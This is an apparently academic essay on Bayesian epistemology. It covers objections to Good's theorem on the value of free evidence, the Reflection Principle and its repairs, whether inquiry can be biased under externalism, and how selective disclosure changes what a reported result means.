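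### Evidence with a cost

The simplest objection to Good's theorem is that evidence is rarely free. If the buyer's test costs 0.3 and gains her 0.2, she should not run it. This limits the theorem's use but doesn't refute it, since she can also use the theorem to work out the most she should pay.

A cheap, weak test may be a worse purchase than an expensive, accurate one. With a prior of 0.9, the buyer would gain nothing from a test that was right for 90% of devices of either kind, because even a fail would lower her credence only to 1/2. A test that was right 95% of the time would gain her 0.05. QuantEcon cites a result of Radner and Stiglitz that explains why such thresholds are common. The first small improvement in accuracy often adds almost no value, so demand can jump from zero to a substantial amount as the price of information falls.

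Information that costs no money may still not be free in Good's sense. In Bradley and Steele's example, a friend offers to reveal the end of a novel, which would spoil the book. Looking can also change how other people behave. Suppose an insurer charges a premium of 0.25 and will pay the buyer 1 if a device she accepts turns out to be faulty, but refuses anyone who has seen a test result. If she insures and accepts without looking, her expected utility is 0.25. If she looks, she cannot buy the insurance, and her expected utility falls to 0.2.

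*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that a person's actions do not affect the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This assumption can fail in games, and additional information can then lower expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Such cases matter for publication, where several parties may react to the same result. But they do not support premise 2, because information that changed nothing could not lower expected utility in this way.

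### Avoiding risk

A deeper objection is that a rational person may not have to maximise expected utility. We can calculate expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each successive improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. The philosopher Lara Buchak allows a person to replace this probability with a function of it, such as its square. Squaring a probability between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more.

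Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a lottery with a hundred tickets to show why someone who follows this rule may refuse free evidence. The first option pays $1,000 whichever ticket she holds. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. If she squares the probabilities and treats dollars as utility, the second option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990, so she prefers the first. If she then learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven, the second option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so she will choose it instead. If she learns that it is one of the others, the two options pay the same. Finding out which group her ticket is in before she chooses would therefore give her the same payoff on every ticket as the second option, which she now considers worse, so she would rather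 not find out.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that such a person can have reason to avoid the evidence even if she sets practical concerns aside and cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs. Suppose that her credence is 0.65 and that the evidence would move it to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal probability. On their measure of accuracy for someone who squares probabilities, where 0 is perfect, her risk-weighted accuracy is about −0.455 if she does not look and −0.470 if she does. Looking is worse because she gives more weight than an expected-utility maximiser to the possibility that the evidence will mislead her, and the potential gain in accuracy from such a small change in credence is too small to outweigh this.

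Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether we should conclude that avoiding evidence can be reasonable or that this attitude to risk is unreasonable. They also assume that she will choose whatever looks best to her after learning the result. Someone who could decide in advance to take the $1,000, and keep to that decision, would have no reason to avoid looking. Whichever conclusion is right, the evidence about the ticket is informative, and she avoids it because it would change her choice.

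### Credences that widen

The last objection concerns people whose credences are not single numbers. Someone with little information may have an imprecise credence, which Bradley and Steele represent as a set of probability functions. In their example, ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns in unknown proportions, with ten marbles in each. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 1/2, because every marble is equally likely to be drawn and half of them are black. But a person who learns which urn the coin selected knows nothing about the mixture inside it, so her credence in black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening, which happens whichever urn was selected, is called dilation.

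Every probability function in her set still satisfies premise 1. For example, one function gives black a probability of 1 for the first urn and 0 for the second, which averages to 1/2. Yet she can predict with certainty that her credence as a whole will become less precise.

This can make free evidence harmful. Suppose she can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before she learns which urn it is, the bet's expected value is 1, and she should take it. Afterwards, its expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. If she follows a cautious rule and picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, she will then refuse the bet and get 0. She would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

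Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule. A more permissive rule excludes an option only if another option is better according to every probability function in the set. They prove that someone who follows this rule is never required to pay to avoid free evidence, although she is allowed to. The updating rule may also be at fault, since *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the same imprecise model can produce dilation under one updating rule and not under another. Bradley and Steele do not think dilation is a good enough reason to abandon the standard updating rule.

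As with risk avoidance, the problem arises because the person will later make a choice that she would not endorse now. If she could commit to taking the bet whichever urn she learned about, its expected value would still be 1, and the evidence would do her no harm. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, prove more generally that if people can commit in advance to a plan for every result, Blackwell's ordering holds for a broad class of uncertainty-averse preferences, as well as for expected utility maximisers.

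## The Reflection Principle and attempts to bias one's own inquiry

The martingale property concerns the credences that Bayes' rule gives for each possible result. A person may expect to end up with other credences, because she may misread the result, forget it or fall for a sales pitch. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle, under which a person's present credence should match the credence she expects to hold later, however she comes to hold it. If he was right, premise 1 applies to every change of belief that a person can foresee, including changes unrelated to evidence.

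### Two forms of the principle

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle for any proposition A, where Cr₀ stands for a person's present credences and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time:

Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Under the Reflection Principle, a person's credence in A should be r on the supposition that she will later have credence r in A. She thus treats her later self as an expert. The buyer of the device does this if she is sure that she will follow Bayes' rule. Her credence that the device is sound will be 2/3 if and only if it passes. Supposing that she will have that credence is therefore equivalent to supposing that the device passes, and the probability that it is sound given a pass is 2/3.

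The expected-value form follows from the conditional one. Multiply both sides by the probability that her later credence will be r, and add up the products for all values of r. The left side becomes her present credence in A, and the right side becomes the average of her possible later credences:

Cr₀(A) = the sum, over all r, of r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

For someone who is sure to follow Bayes' rule, this equation is the martingale property.

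The conditional form is stricter than the expected-value form. The cautious reader described earlier underreacts to every result, but she satisfies the expected-value form because her errors cancel on average. She violates the conditional form because she will hold a credence of 0.6 only if the device passes, and her present credence that the device is sound, given that it passes, is 2/3.

### The Dutch book argument

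Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose the buyer, whose credence that her device is sound is 0.5, is about to attend a sales demonstration by a salesman who is equally persuasive about sound and faulty devices. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he will raise her credence to 0.9, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.5, so her expected later credence is 0.7. Since his success does not depend on whether the device is sound, her current credence conditional on his persuading her is still 0.5, but the principle requires 0.9.

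A bookmaker who knows this can offer her two bets before the demonstration. In the conditional bet, she wins $50 if the device is faulty and loses $50 if it is sound, but the bet is off unless her credence rises to 0.9. In the side bet, she wins $20 if her credence rises and loses $20 if it does not. If it rises, he offers a late bet, in which she wins $10 if the device is sound and loses $90 if it is faulty. At a credence of 0.9, she considers this fair too.

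| | Persuaded, device sound | Persuaded, device faulty | Not persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | −$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$20 | +$20 | −$20 |
| Late bet | +$10 | −$90 | no bet |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |

Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* gives the payoffs for the general case. With a stake of $100, the sure loss is $100 times the difference between the two credences (0.4 here) times the probability that the later credence occurs (0.5). If the difference has the opposite sign, the bookmaker reverses the bets.

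Van Fraassen concluded that people should obey the principle. But to obey it, the buyer would have to treat being persuaded as strong evidence that the device is sound, even though she knows the salesman is just as persuasive when the device is faulty. A better remedy seems to be for her to resolve not to bet after the demonstration. By her present credences, the conditional bet and the side bet in the table are fair, but the late bet has an expected value of −$40 and she has a 0.5 probability of taking it, which accounts for the whole loss of $20.

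### A drug, a forgotten dinner and the Sirens

Most philosophers now reject the principle as a general requirement. In one of the best-known counterexamples, David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle implies that someone who is certain she will soon take the drug should already have that credence.

Foreseen forgetting causes the same problem. In an example from William Talbott, a diner eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. Her later credence that she had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but she would be foolish to doubt it now, while she is eating.

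Frank Arntzenius showed that the threat of forgetting is enough to make Reflection fail. A traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on the toss of a fair coin. If he goes by sea, monks will replace his memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. If he goes by the mountains, nobody will tamper with his memory, and on the way he is certain of his route. But once he arrives, he will be unable to rule out that his memories were replaced, so his credence that he came by the mountains will fall to 1/2.

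Van Fraassen (1995) replied that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his judgement. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they come within earshot, which makes sense only if he refuses to treat his later self as an expert. According to Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, van Fraassen argued that a person's epistemic self ceases to exist in such cases, so they are not exceptions to the principle. Spohn calls this reply strange. It would also make the principle useless for planning, because the buyer will still have to pay for whatever she orders after the demonstration.

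Van Fraassen also argued, without using Dutch books, that anyone who follows Bayes' rule must satisfy the principle. Rescorla, following Jonathan Weisberg, objects that this holds only if the person is certain that she will follow the rule and that she will know her own credences when she does. The traveller to Shangri-La and the buyer at the demonstration are not certain that they will follow the rule.

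Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, are more sympathetic, arguing that the principle, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than it looks. As Briggs recounts their proposal, it describes "Rational Joe", who corrects his mistakes as soon as he notices them and thinks himself as likely to overrate his future evidence as to underrate it, so he expects his later credences to be right on average. Briggs answers that most people know of faults in their own thinking that they cannot correct, and that it would be unwise for them to imitate Joe.

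### Repairs

In each of the counterexamples, the later credence will not be the result of reasoning well from true evidence. Briggs qualifies the principle accordingly, so that a person should satisfy the conditional form if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs proves this version from the laws of probability, given some idealizing assumptions, including that the person's possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

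Hardly anyone can be certain of her own future reasoning, so Briggs adds a version for people who have doubts, called Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is how far the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi reports the outcome of a fair coin toss. There is a 90% chance that he knows it, and otherwise he guesses, but he is so eloquent that his listener will be certain he is right. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The listener will have a credence of 1, so D is 0.05. For the sales demonstration D is 0.4, and subtracting it from 0.9 gives 0.5. For the cautious reader after a pass D is about −0.07, because her credence will be lower than her evidence supports.

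The formula holds for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability, so it cannot determine how much a person should trust herself. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which also follows from those laws and is useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier parts. The buyer can estimate how much a salesman usually inflates her confidence and correct for it.

Briggs does not accept every proposed counterexample to the Reflection Principle. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but who knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. According to Briggs, if she expects to reason well from true and representative evidence, she should lower her credence now, even though the contrary evidence has not yet arrived, because her colleagues'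 record is already evidence about her own discovery.

That leaves the Dutch book, which seemed to support the principle without qualification. Briggs distinguishes two faults that a Dutch book can expose. A person is incoherent if a fixed set of bets that she considers fair would lose money in every possible situation. She is merely self-doubting if she suspects that she is, or will become, incoherent. If the salesman fails to persuade the buyer, she makes only the conditional bet and the side bet. Those two bets would have won her $70 if he had persuaded her and the device had been faulty. Since this fixed set of bets does not lose in every situation, she is only self-doubting, which is reasonable for someone about to meet a good salesman.

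Rescorla reaches the same $70 by a different argument. The bookmaker must know the buyer's credence after the demonstration to decide whether to offer the late bet. If he wrongly thinks she was not persuaded, he does not offer it, and she keeps $70 if the device is faulty. Rescorla also shows that if people can become certain of falsehoods, including falsehoods about their own credences, no bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a person who obeys the laws of probability and Bayes' rule, even if she violates the Reflection Principle. Someone who updates in any other way remains exposed to a sure loss.

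Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, restricts the principle to changes of belief that come from learning. In the counterexamples, something other than new information affects how beliefs change. He derives the restricted principle in three ways. The first uses Dutch books, the second treats credences as best estimates of the truth, and the third requires all learning to satisfy Good's theorem, so that a person never expects learning to worsen her decisions.

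The sales demonstration fails this last condition. Suppose the buyer would gain 1 from accepting a sound device and lose 2 from accepting a faulty one. At a credence of 0.5 she would reject the device, since accepting has an expected utility of −0.5, but at 0.9 she would accept it. Attending the demonstration therefore lowers her expected utility, calculated with her present credences, by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she can see this in advance, she has reason not to count the demonstration as learning. Real demonstrations are harder to classify because salesmen mix facts with charm. For these, Briggs's proposed correction is more useful than a yes-or-no test.

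Spohn reverses the principle for changes that make a person's judgement worse. Someone who has forgotten things or is drunk should defer to her earlier credences if she can find out what they were. If the diner later finds a diary entry recording her certainty that she was eating spaghetti, she should trust the entry over her estimate of 0.1. Spohn leaves the person to judge which of her two states is better informed. The buyer would benefit from writing down her credence before the demonstration and checking the note before she orders.

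### Choosing evidence in order to be convinced

The repaired principle leaves open another way to steer one's beliefs, which requires no drug or faulty reasoning. Suppose the buyer has paid for her device, cannot return it, and would like to believe it is sound whether or not it is. Could she choose what to investigate so that she can expect the evidence to favour that conclusion?

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow asks this question about a man who wants to believe that his colleagues like him. An inquiry is biased towards a proposition if the expected change in the proposition's evidential support is positive, biased against it if the expected change is negative, and unbiased if it is zero. The buyer's test is unbiased, and so is any inquiry that is certain to settle whether the proposition is true. If the initial support is x, it rises by 1 − x with probability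 x and falls by x with probability 1 − x, so the expected change is zero.

The definition concerns what the evidence supports, not what the person ends up believing. If she printed the arguments in favour in a clean, bold font and the arguments against in Comic Sans, she might well find the former more convincing, but she would not have changed the evidence. Salow also sets aside plans that rely on forgetting, such as asking a friend to compliment her in a year's time, when she will have forgotten the request. He also excludes cases where the person's own action is the evidence, as when taking up smoking makes lung cancer more probable.

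Derek Parfit thought that selective reading would work. He suggested that people who want to believe that God exists might "read books written by believers, and avoid books by atheists". They might still meet a strong argument against God's existence, but they would have reduced the risk.

Salow replies that a reader who knows how an author selected the facts has already allowed for the selection. Suppose the buyer decides to read only a review by an admirer of the device. An admirer can make a strong case with probability 0.9 if the device is sound and, because he leaves out unfavorable facts, with probability 0.6 even if it is faulty. The buyer therefore has a probability of 0.75 of finding a strong case, which would raise her credence that the device is sound from 0.5 to only 0.6. A weak case would lower it to 0.2, because an admirer can usually make a strong case for a sound device. Her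 expected credence is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before she reads the review. Choosing this review makes good news more likely, but good news then raises her credence less and bad news lowers it more.

Parfit's advice would work on a reader who ignored the selection. Suppose the buyer took the admirer for a neutral reviewer, who would make a strong case for only 20% of faulty devices. Her credence would rise to about 0.82 after reading a strong case and fall to about 0.11 after reading a weak one. Given how often the admirer actually makes a strong case, it would average about 0.64. Salow accepts that people often give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so such strategies may well produce the beliefs they want. But the strategies work because people misjudge the evidence, and someone planning to use one must know about the selection when she chooses the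 book and overlook it when she reads.

A jury is in a similar position after the prosecution's speech. The jurors have heard a fairly strong case for guilt, but they knew beforehand that the prosecutor would mention only incriminating facts. If the case is no stronger than they expected, they have little reason yet to convict. The same reasoning applies to an audience that knows a discloser's rule for choosing which results to publish. It also explains why a loyal friend can't help the man who wants to feel popular. If he asks the friend to speak up only if his colleagues like him, the friend's silence will be evidence that they don't.

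Deciding when to stop does not bias an inquiry either, although it can change the chance of reaching a particular level of support. Suppose the buyer wants to finish with a credence above 1/2 and has time for two tests. If she always runs both, she needs two passes, which have a probability of 0.4 and would raise her credence to 4/5. If she stops as soon as the device passes, she will finish above 1/2 with probability 0.6. Her possible posteriors are then 2/3 after an immediate pass (probability 0.6), 2/5 after a fail and a pass (0.2), and 1/10 after two fails (0.2). They still average 0.5. Stopping early makes her more likely to finish above 1/2, but she can no longer reach 4/5.

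In a more surprising case from Salow, someone tosses a coin that is either fair or biased towards heads, and stops when heads are in the lead. Heads are certain to take the lead eventually, but this does not guarantee evidence of bias, because 50 heads and 49 tails would support the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Long sequences of this kind are less likely than short ones that favour bias, but the short ones usually favour it only weakly.

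### When evidence does not settle what the evidence is

Salow acknowledges that none of these examples amounts to a proof. His general argument assumes the access principle. Under this principle, if a proposition is part of a person's evidence, her evidence entails that it is (positive access), and if it is not, her evidence entails that it is not (negative access). So she can always work out from her evidence exactly what evidence she has.

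Many philosophers reject this. Externalists about evidence hold that a person's evidence can depend on facts about her surroundings that she cannot check. They may say that someone who looks at a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone who looks at a white wall under red light has only the evidence that it looks red. The second person cannot tell that this is all the evidence she has, so negative access fails for her.

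If the externalists are right about the wall, an inquiry can be biased. Salow describes how his would-be popular man could exploit this, and the same method works for the device. The buyer finds a white wall and a friend who knows the device's condition. The friend paints the wall red if the device is sound and shines a red light on it if the device is faulty. Then she looks at the wall. If the device is sound, she has conclusive evidence that the wall is red, and so that the device is sound. If it is faulty, her evidence leaves both possibilities open, and the support stays at 0.5. Her expected support is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

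A different kind of case, adapted from Timothy Williamson, uses a clock without markings. Its hand can point in any of sixty directions, and a viewer can tell where it is only to within one step on either side. The friend sets the hand to 53 if the device is sound, and tosses a coin between 52 and 54 if it is faulty. At 53, the buyer's evidence leaves all three positions open, so she learns nothing. At 52, her evidence rules out 54 but not 53. This removes half of the probability she gave to "faulty" and none of what she gave to "sound", so the support for "sound" rises to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. The support also rises to 2/3 at 54, where her evidence rules out 52 but not 53.

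| Set-up | Support if sound | Support if faulty | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Clock | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Wall and clock | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In both the wall and the clock cases, support rises whatever condition the device is in. Salow takes it as obvious that nobody can reassure herself this way, and concludes that the externalists have misdescribed the evidence.

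The wall example also shows where the proof of the martingale property breaks down. The proof multiplies by the probability of receiving a piece of evidence and divides by the probability that the evidence is true, so the two must be equal to cancel. When the device is faulty, the buyer's evidence is only that the wall is red or white. This is certain to be true, but the probability that she is left with nothing stronger is only 0.5. If she could tell that she had nothing stronger, she could infer that the device was faulty, so the support would drop to 0 and the average would return to 0.5. A test that prints "pass" or "fail" avoids this problem as long as the buyer can always tell which word she is reading.

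Salow proves that the connection is general. If the access principle holds, a person's possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, as Briggs assumes, and it follows that no inquiry is biased. (He also assumes, among other things, that there are finitely many possible bodies of evidence, that all evidence is true, and that the person loses no information.) Conversely, any failure of access contains a pattern like the wall's or the clock's, so someone who knew about it could use it to set up a biased inquiry. Salow accepts the access principle because he finds such inquiries absurd.

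### Externalist replies

An externalist can look for less contrived examples. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio points out that people who mistake a fake for the real thing can often still recognise the real thing when they see it. In a similar case of Salow's, a man waits in a café for an old school friend. Several strangers look vaguely familiar, and he cannot rule out that one of them is her, but when she comes in he knows her at once. Salow answers that if the man was sure beforehand that he would recognise her, then a woman's looking only vaguely familiar is evidence that she is somebody else. If he was not sure, he has no way to bias an inquiry in this case.

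For the clock, Salow follows Robert Stalnaker's suggestion that the viewer's evidence depends on her best guess about the hand's position. With the hand at 52, she may well guess 51. If she knows that her guesses are never two steps out, she can then rule out 53 and conclude that the device is faulty, so she can get bad news from the clock after all.

Externalists might instead say that the evidence does favour "sound" in these cases, but that a reasonable person would not become more confident, because she cannot tell what her evidence is. The combination of wall and clock makes this hard to maintain, since the buyer knows from the set-up that, whatever she saw, her evidence now supports "sound" more than it did. It would be odd for her to know this and leave her credence unchanged.

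Salow admits that the access principle is a radical conclusion and gives what may be the best argument against it. Rational people can be wrong about almost any subject, and only truths can be evidence. So a rational person may believe something false and fail to notice that it is not part of her evidence. If negative access held, her evidence would entail that the false belief was not part of it, and she would be irrational not to notice. He also suggests a weaker position, that the access principle sometimes fails but rational people must always be sure that it holds for them.

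In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das reasons in the opposite direction. He starts from the views that evidence can include facts about the external world and that people should update by Bayes' rule, and argues that these views make biased inquiry possible. His definition of bias is stricter than Salow's because it requires the person's credence to rise whatever happens.

In his main example, someone is about to look at and smell a wall. Her credence that it is both red and made of sandalwood is 0.99. She gives 0.005 to its being white under red light and 0.005 to its being ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, and she knows that at most one of her senses will deceive her. If the wall is red sandalwood, her evidence is conclusive and her credence rises to 1. If it is white, smelling it still gives her conclusive evidence of sandalwood, which rules out the perfume but not the red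 light, so her credence rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If it is ordinary wood, seeing it rules out the white wall, and her credence rises by the same amount.

This is a counterexample to Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Suppose she must choose between a ticket that pays $1,000 if the wall is red sandalwood and a guaranteed $992.50. She now values the ticket at $990, so she prefers the money. After examining the wall, she will value the ticket at about $995 or more and choose it, whatever the wall is made of. By her present credences, examining the wall costs her $2.50, so she should choose before she enters the room. Das proves that some decision of this kind exists for any inquiry that is guaranteed to raise a credence. Good's own argument was about inquiries whose possible bodies of evidence do not overlap.

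Das reports that Kevin Dorst denies that such an inquiry can occur. Dorst accepts nestedness, the condition that whenever two possible bodies of evidence are compatible, one includes everything in the other. Seeing only that the wall is red and smelling only that it is sandalwood are compatible, but neither includes the other, so nestedness rules out the example. The economist John Geanakoplos had shown that nestedness preserves the value of information if evidence is always true and positive access holds.

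The martingale property can still fail when nestedness holds. Salow's painted wall satisfies nestedness, because the evidence in the good case includes all the evidence in the bad case, yet the expected support rises from 0.5 to 0.75. On Dorst's view, then, free evidence could always be worth having even when its expected effect on support is not zero.

Das finds nestedness hard to motivate for an externalist. One way to satisfy it is to suppose that when a person's eyes deceive her, her nose also stops giving her evidence, but people with poor sight still learn things by smell. Dorst instead supposes that the person's evidence in the two deceptive cases has nothing in common. She would then have to rule out some of the situations in which the wall is both red and sandalwood just by seeing that it is red, and Das cannot see how looking at it could let her do that.

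Das also considers giving up one of his two starting points. One option is to restrict a person's evidence to how things appear to her. But people can be wrong about appearances too. Someone who puts her hand under an ice-cold tap expecting hot water may briefly mistake the cold for heat. The restriction also makes it hard to explain how anyone could have good reason to believe in an external world. The other option is to abandon Bayes' rule. Suppose that evidence can be false, and that a person's evidence will be that a wall is red whether or not it is. If her credence that the wall is red is 0.99, the only unbiased policy is to leave it there. She would then be less than certain of something her evidence entails.

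## Disclosure rules and the meaning of a reported result

A buyer who reads that her device passed a test knows what the report says, but learning that the discloser reported a pass is different from learning that the device passed. He might have reported nothing, or reported a different test. A Bayesian buyer conditions on everything she knows, including his choice to report this result.

*Filtered Evidence*, a page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Statisticians had already encountered the same problem in probability puzzles and in data with missing entries.

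### Being true and being reported

In an old puzzle, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and a puts his own chance of dying at 2/3. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If the jailer names b, then a may reason that the survivor is either himself or c, so his chance of dying has dropped to 1/2. He would reason the same way if the jailer named c. He can therefore foresee that his credence will drop from 2/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says, which violates the martingale property, as the witch-hunters' reasoning did.

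Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that prisoner a's mistake is to condition on the fact that b will die rather than on the jailer's saying so. If c survives, the jailer has to name b. If a survives, the jailer can name either b or c, and we assume he picks at random. The jailer is then twice as likely to name b if c survives as if a does, so a's chance of survival is still 1/3.

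Conditioning on the bare fact gives the right answer only if the message is equally probable in every situation where it is true, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition is guaranteed to hold only if no two possible messages can be true together. The jailer's two messages, "b will die" and "c will die", can both be true, and no rule he might follow satisfies the condition for both. If he names b whenever he can, prisoner a is right to put his own chance of survival at 1/2 on hearing b's name, but on hearing c's name he should be certain that he will die.

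The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant knows that there is money behind one of three doors and picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, shows that the room behind it is empty, and offers her the chance to switch to door 3. Whether she should switch depends on the rule he follows:

| Host's rule | Money behind door 1 | Money behind door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an empty door she did not pick, at random if there are two | 1/3 | 2/3 |
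| Opens an empty door she did not pick, door 2 if possible | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens door 2 whatever is behind it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if she picked the money | 1 | 0 |

She sees the same empty room in every row. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses hosts like these to argue that she should condition on both the empty room and the host's decision to show it to her.

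For the device, the two parts separate neatly if we use odds. When the discloser reports a pass, the buyer should multiply her prior odds by two ratios:

(1) P(pass, given sound) / P(pass, given faulty)

(2) P(reported, given a pass and sound) / P(reported, given a pass and faulty)

Ratio (1) comes from the test and equals 2 for a pass. Ratio (2) comes from the discloser's choice, and a reader who takes reports at face value assumes that it is always 1. Premise 4, read literally, means that ratio (1) is always 1.

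Selection does not always distort a published result. Suppose there is only one test, and the maker publishes every pass and hides every fail. His decision depends only on the result, so ratio (2) is 1, and a published pass raises the buyer's credence to 2/3, as it would if he published everything. The selection affects only what she should infer from silence. Ratio (2) differs from 1 when the decision also depends on something else related to the device's condition, such as another test result or the discloser's private knowledge.

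### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and both biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

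Davis (2019) works out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds become 8:1 and the probability is about 0.89. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 1:16 and the probability is about 0.06.

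The probability also depends on the number of flips. If a speaker reports every head, three heads give a probability of 0.8 when he flipped the coin four times and 0.5 when he flipped it six times. Reporting only a small amount of favourable evidence can therefore count against the speaker's case. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* applies this to the backfire effect, in which people who hear arguments against a belief come to hold it more firmly. This response can be rational, though psychologists usually treat it as irrational. If a listener assumes that her opponent has presented his best arguments, and they are weaker than she expected, she has reason to think that the ones he left out are weaker still.

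In a comment below his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should climb during a one-sided speech and drop sharply when the speaker finishes. Suppose the speaker announces his heads one at a time, without saying which flips they were. After the third announcement, the listener knows only that there were at least three heads, which has a probability of 0.997 if the coin favours heads and 0.70 if it favours tails. Her credence that it favours heads should be 0.59. If he then says he has finished, she knows there were exactly three, and her credence should drop to 0.06. If a power cut silenced him at the same point, her credence should stay at 0.59, because the power cut had nothing to do with the coin.

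A reported result is harder to interpret when the audience doesn't know the number of trials. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models a chain of agents who pass on good signals and conceal bad ones. The next agent learns from each additional good signal that there was one more success, but also one more gap in which earlier agents may have concealed any number of failures, including none.

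One remedy for a one-sided speaker is to also listen to someone with the opposite bias, who in the coin example would report the seven tails. Yudkowsky notes that most courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. He thinks this works almost as well as having one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but many questions have more. He also warns against using a speaker's selectivity as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who cares about a dispute probably already knows the best arguments for her own side, so hearing a selected argument against it gives her no reason to suppose there is more evidence in her favour that she hasn't heard.

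### When a whole group selects

A listener who is mistaken about the speaker's disclosure rule may end up far from the truth. In Davis's example, someone flips a coin ten thousand times. The coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, so about a hundred flips land tails. If the listener wrongly believes the speaker is impartial, the speaker could report only those hundred flips and persuade her, without lying, that the coin strongly favours tails.

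If only one speaker does this, her reports will differ from everyone else's, and listeners can learn to discount them. Davis is more worried about groups whose members all select in the same way, because comparing their reports reveals nothing. He imagines a city dominated by a faction called the Greens, whose rivals are the Blues. People there risk losing friends and promotions if they mention more than one pro-Blue fact for every three pro-Green facts. Of the nine facts that bear on a public decision, three favour the Greens, three favour the Blues and three favour neither.

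Davis scores the public discussion by the entropy of the facts that people mention. The score is highest, at log₂ 9 or 3.17, when all nine facts get equal attention. Green partisans who suppress every Blue fact score 2.58. Honest residents who stay within the limit can each mention one Blue fact. Because they choose different ones, all three Blue facts circulate, each mentioned a third as often as each of the other six, and the score is 3.03.

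Davis admits that he made up these assumptions. His score also measures how evenly a discussion covers the facts, not how accurate its audience's beliefs are. A resident who knows about the three-to-one limit can give each mention of a Blue fact three times the weight and recover the even coverage. A newcomer who has heard that everyone in the group speaks freely will not know to do this. Davis concludes that people who cannot avoid selecting should at least tell their audience how they do it: "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind!"

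### Two tests and one reported pass

Suppose now that the buyer's device takes its test twice, and that for a device of either kind the first result has no effect on the second. The discloser sees both results. If the device passed at least once, he reports one pass, and otherwise he stays silent. The audience knows that there were two tests, and it knows his rule. (Why he would adopt such a rule is a separate matter.)

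A sound device fails both tests with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a faulty one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Among a hundred devices, half of them sound, we should therefore expect:

| | One pass reported | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Faulty | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

After a report, the probability that the device is sound is 48/80, or 0.6. Someone who overlooked the selection would say 2/3. After silence, the probability is 2/20, or 0.1. The expected posterior is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so premise 1 also holds for selected results, as long as the audience conditions on the right event.

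Suppose the discloser names the test that the device passed, and picks one at random if it passed both. If the device passed the first test, he always reports that pass when the second result was a fail, and reports it half the time when the second was also a pass. Given a pass on the first test, the probability that he reports it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for a sound device and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for a faulty one. Ratio (1) is 2 and ratio (2) is 3/4, so the odds that the device is sound become 1.5:1, which is a probability of 0.6.

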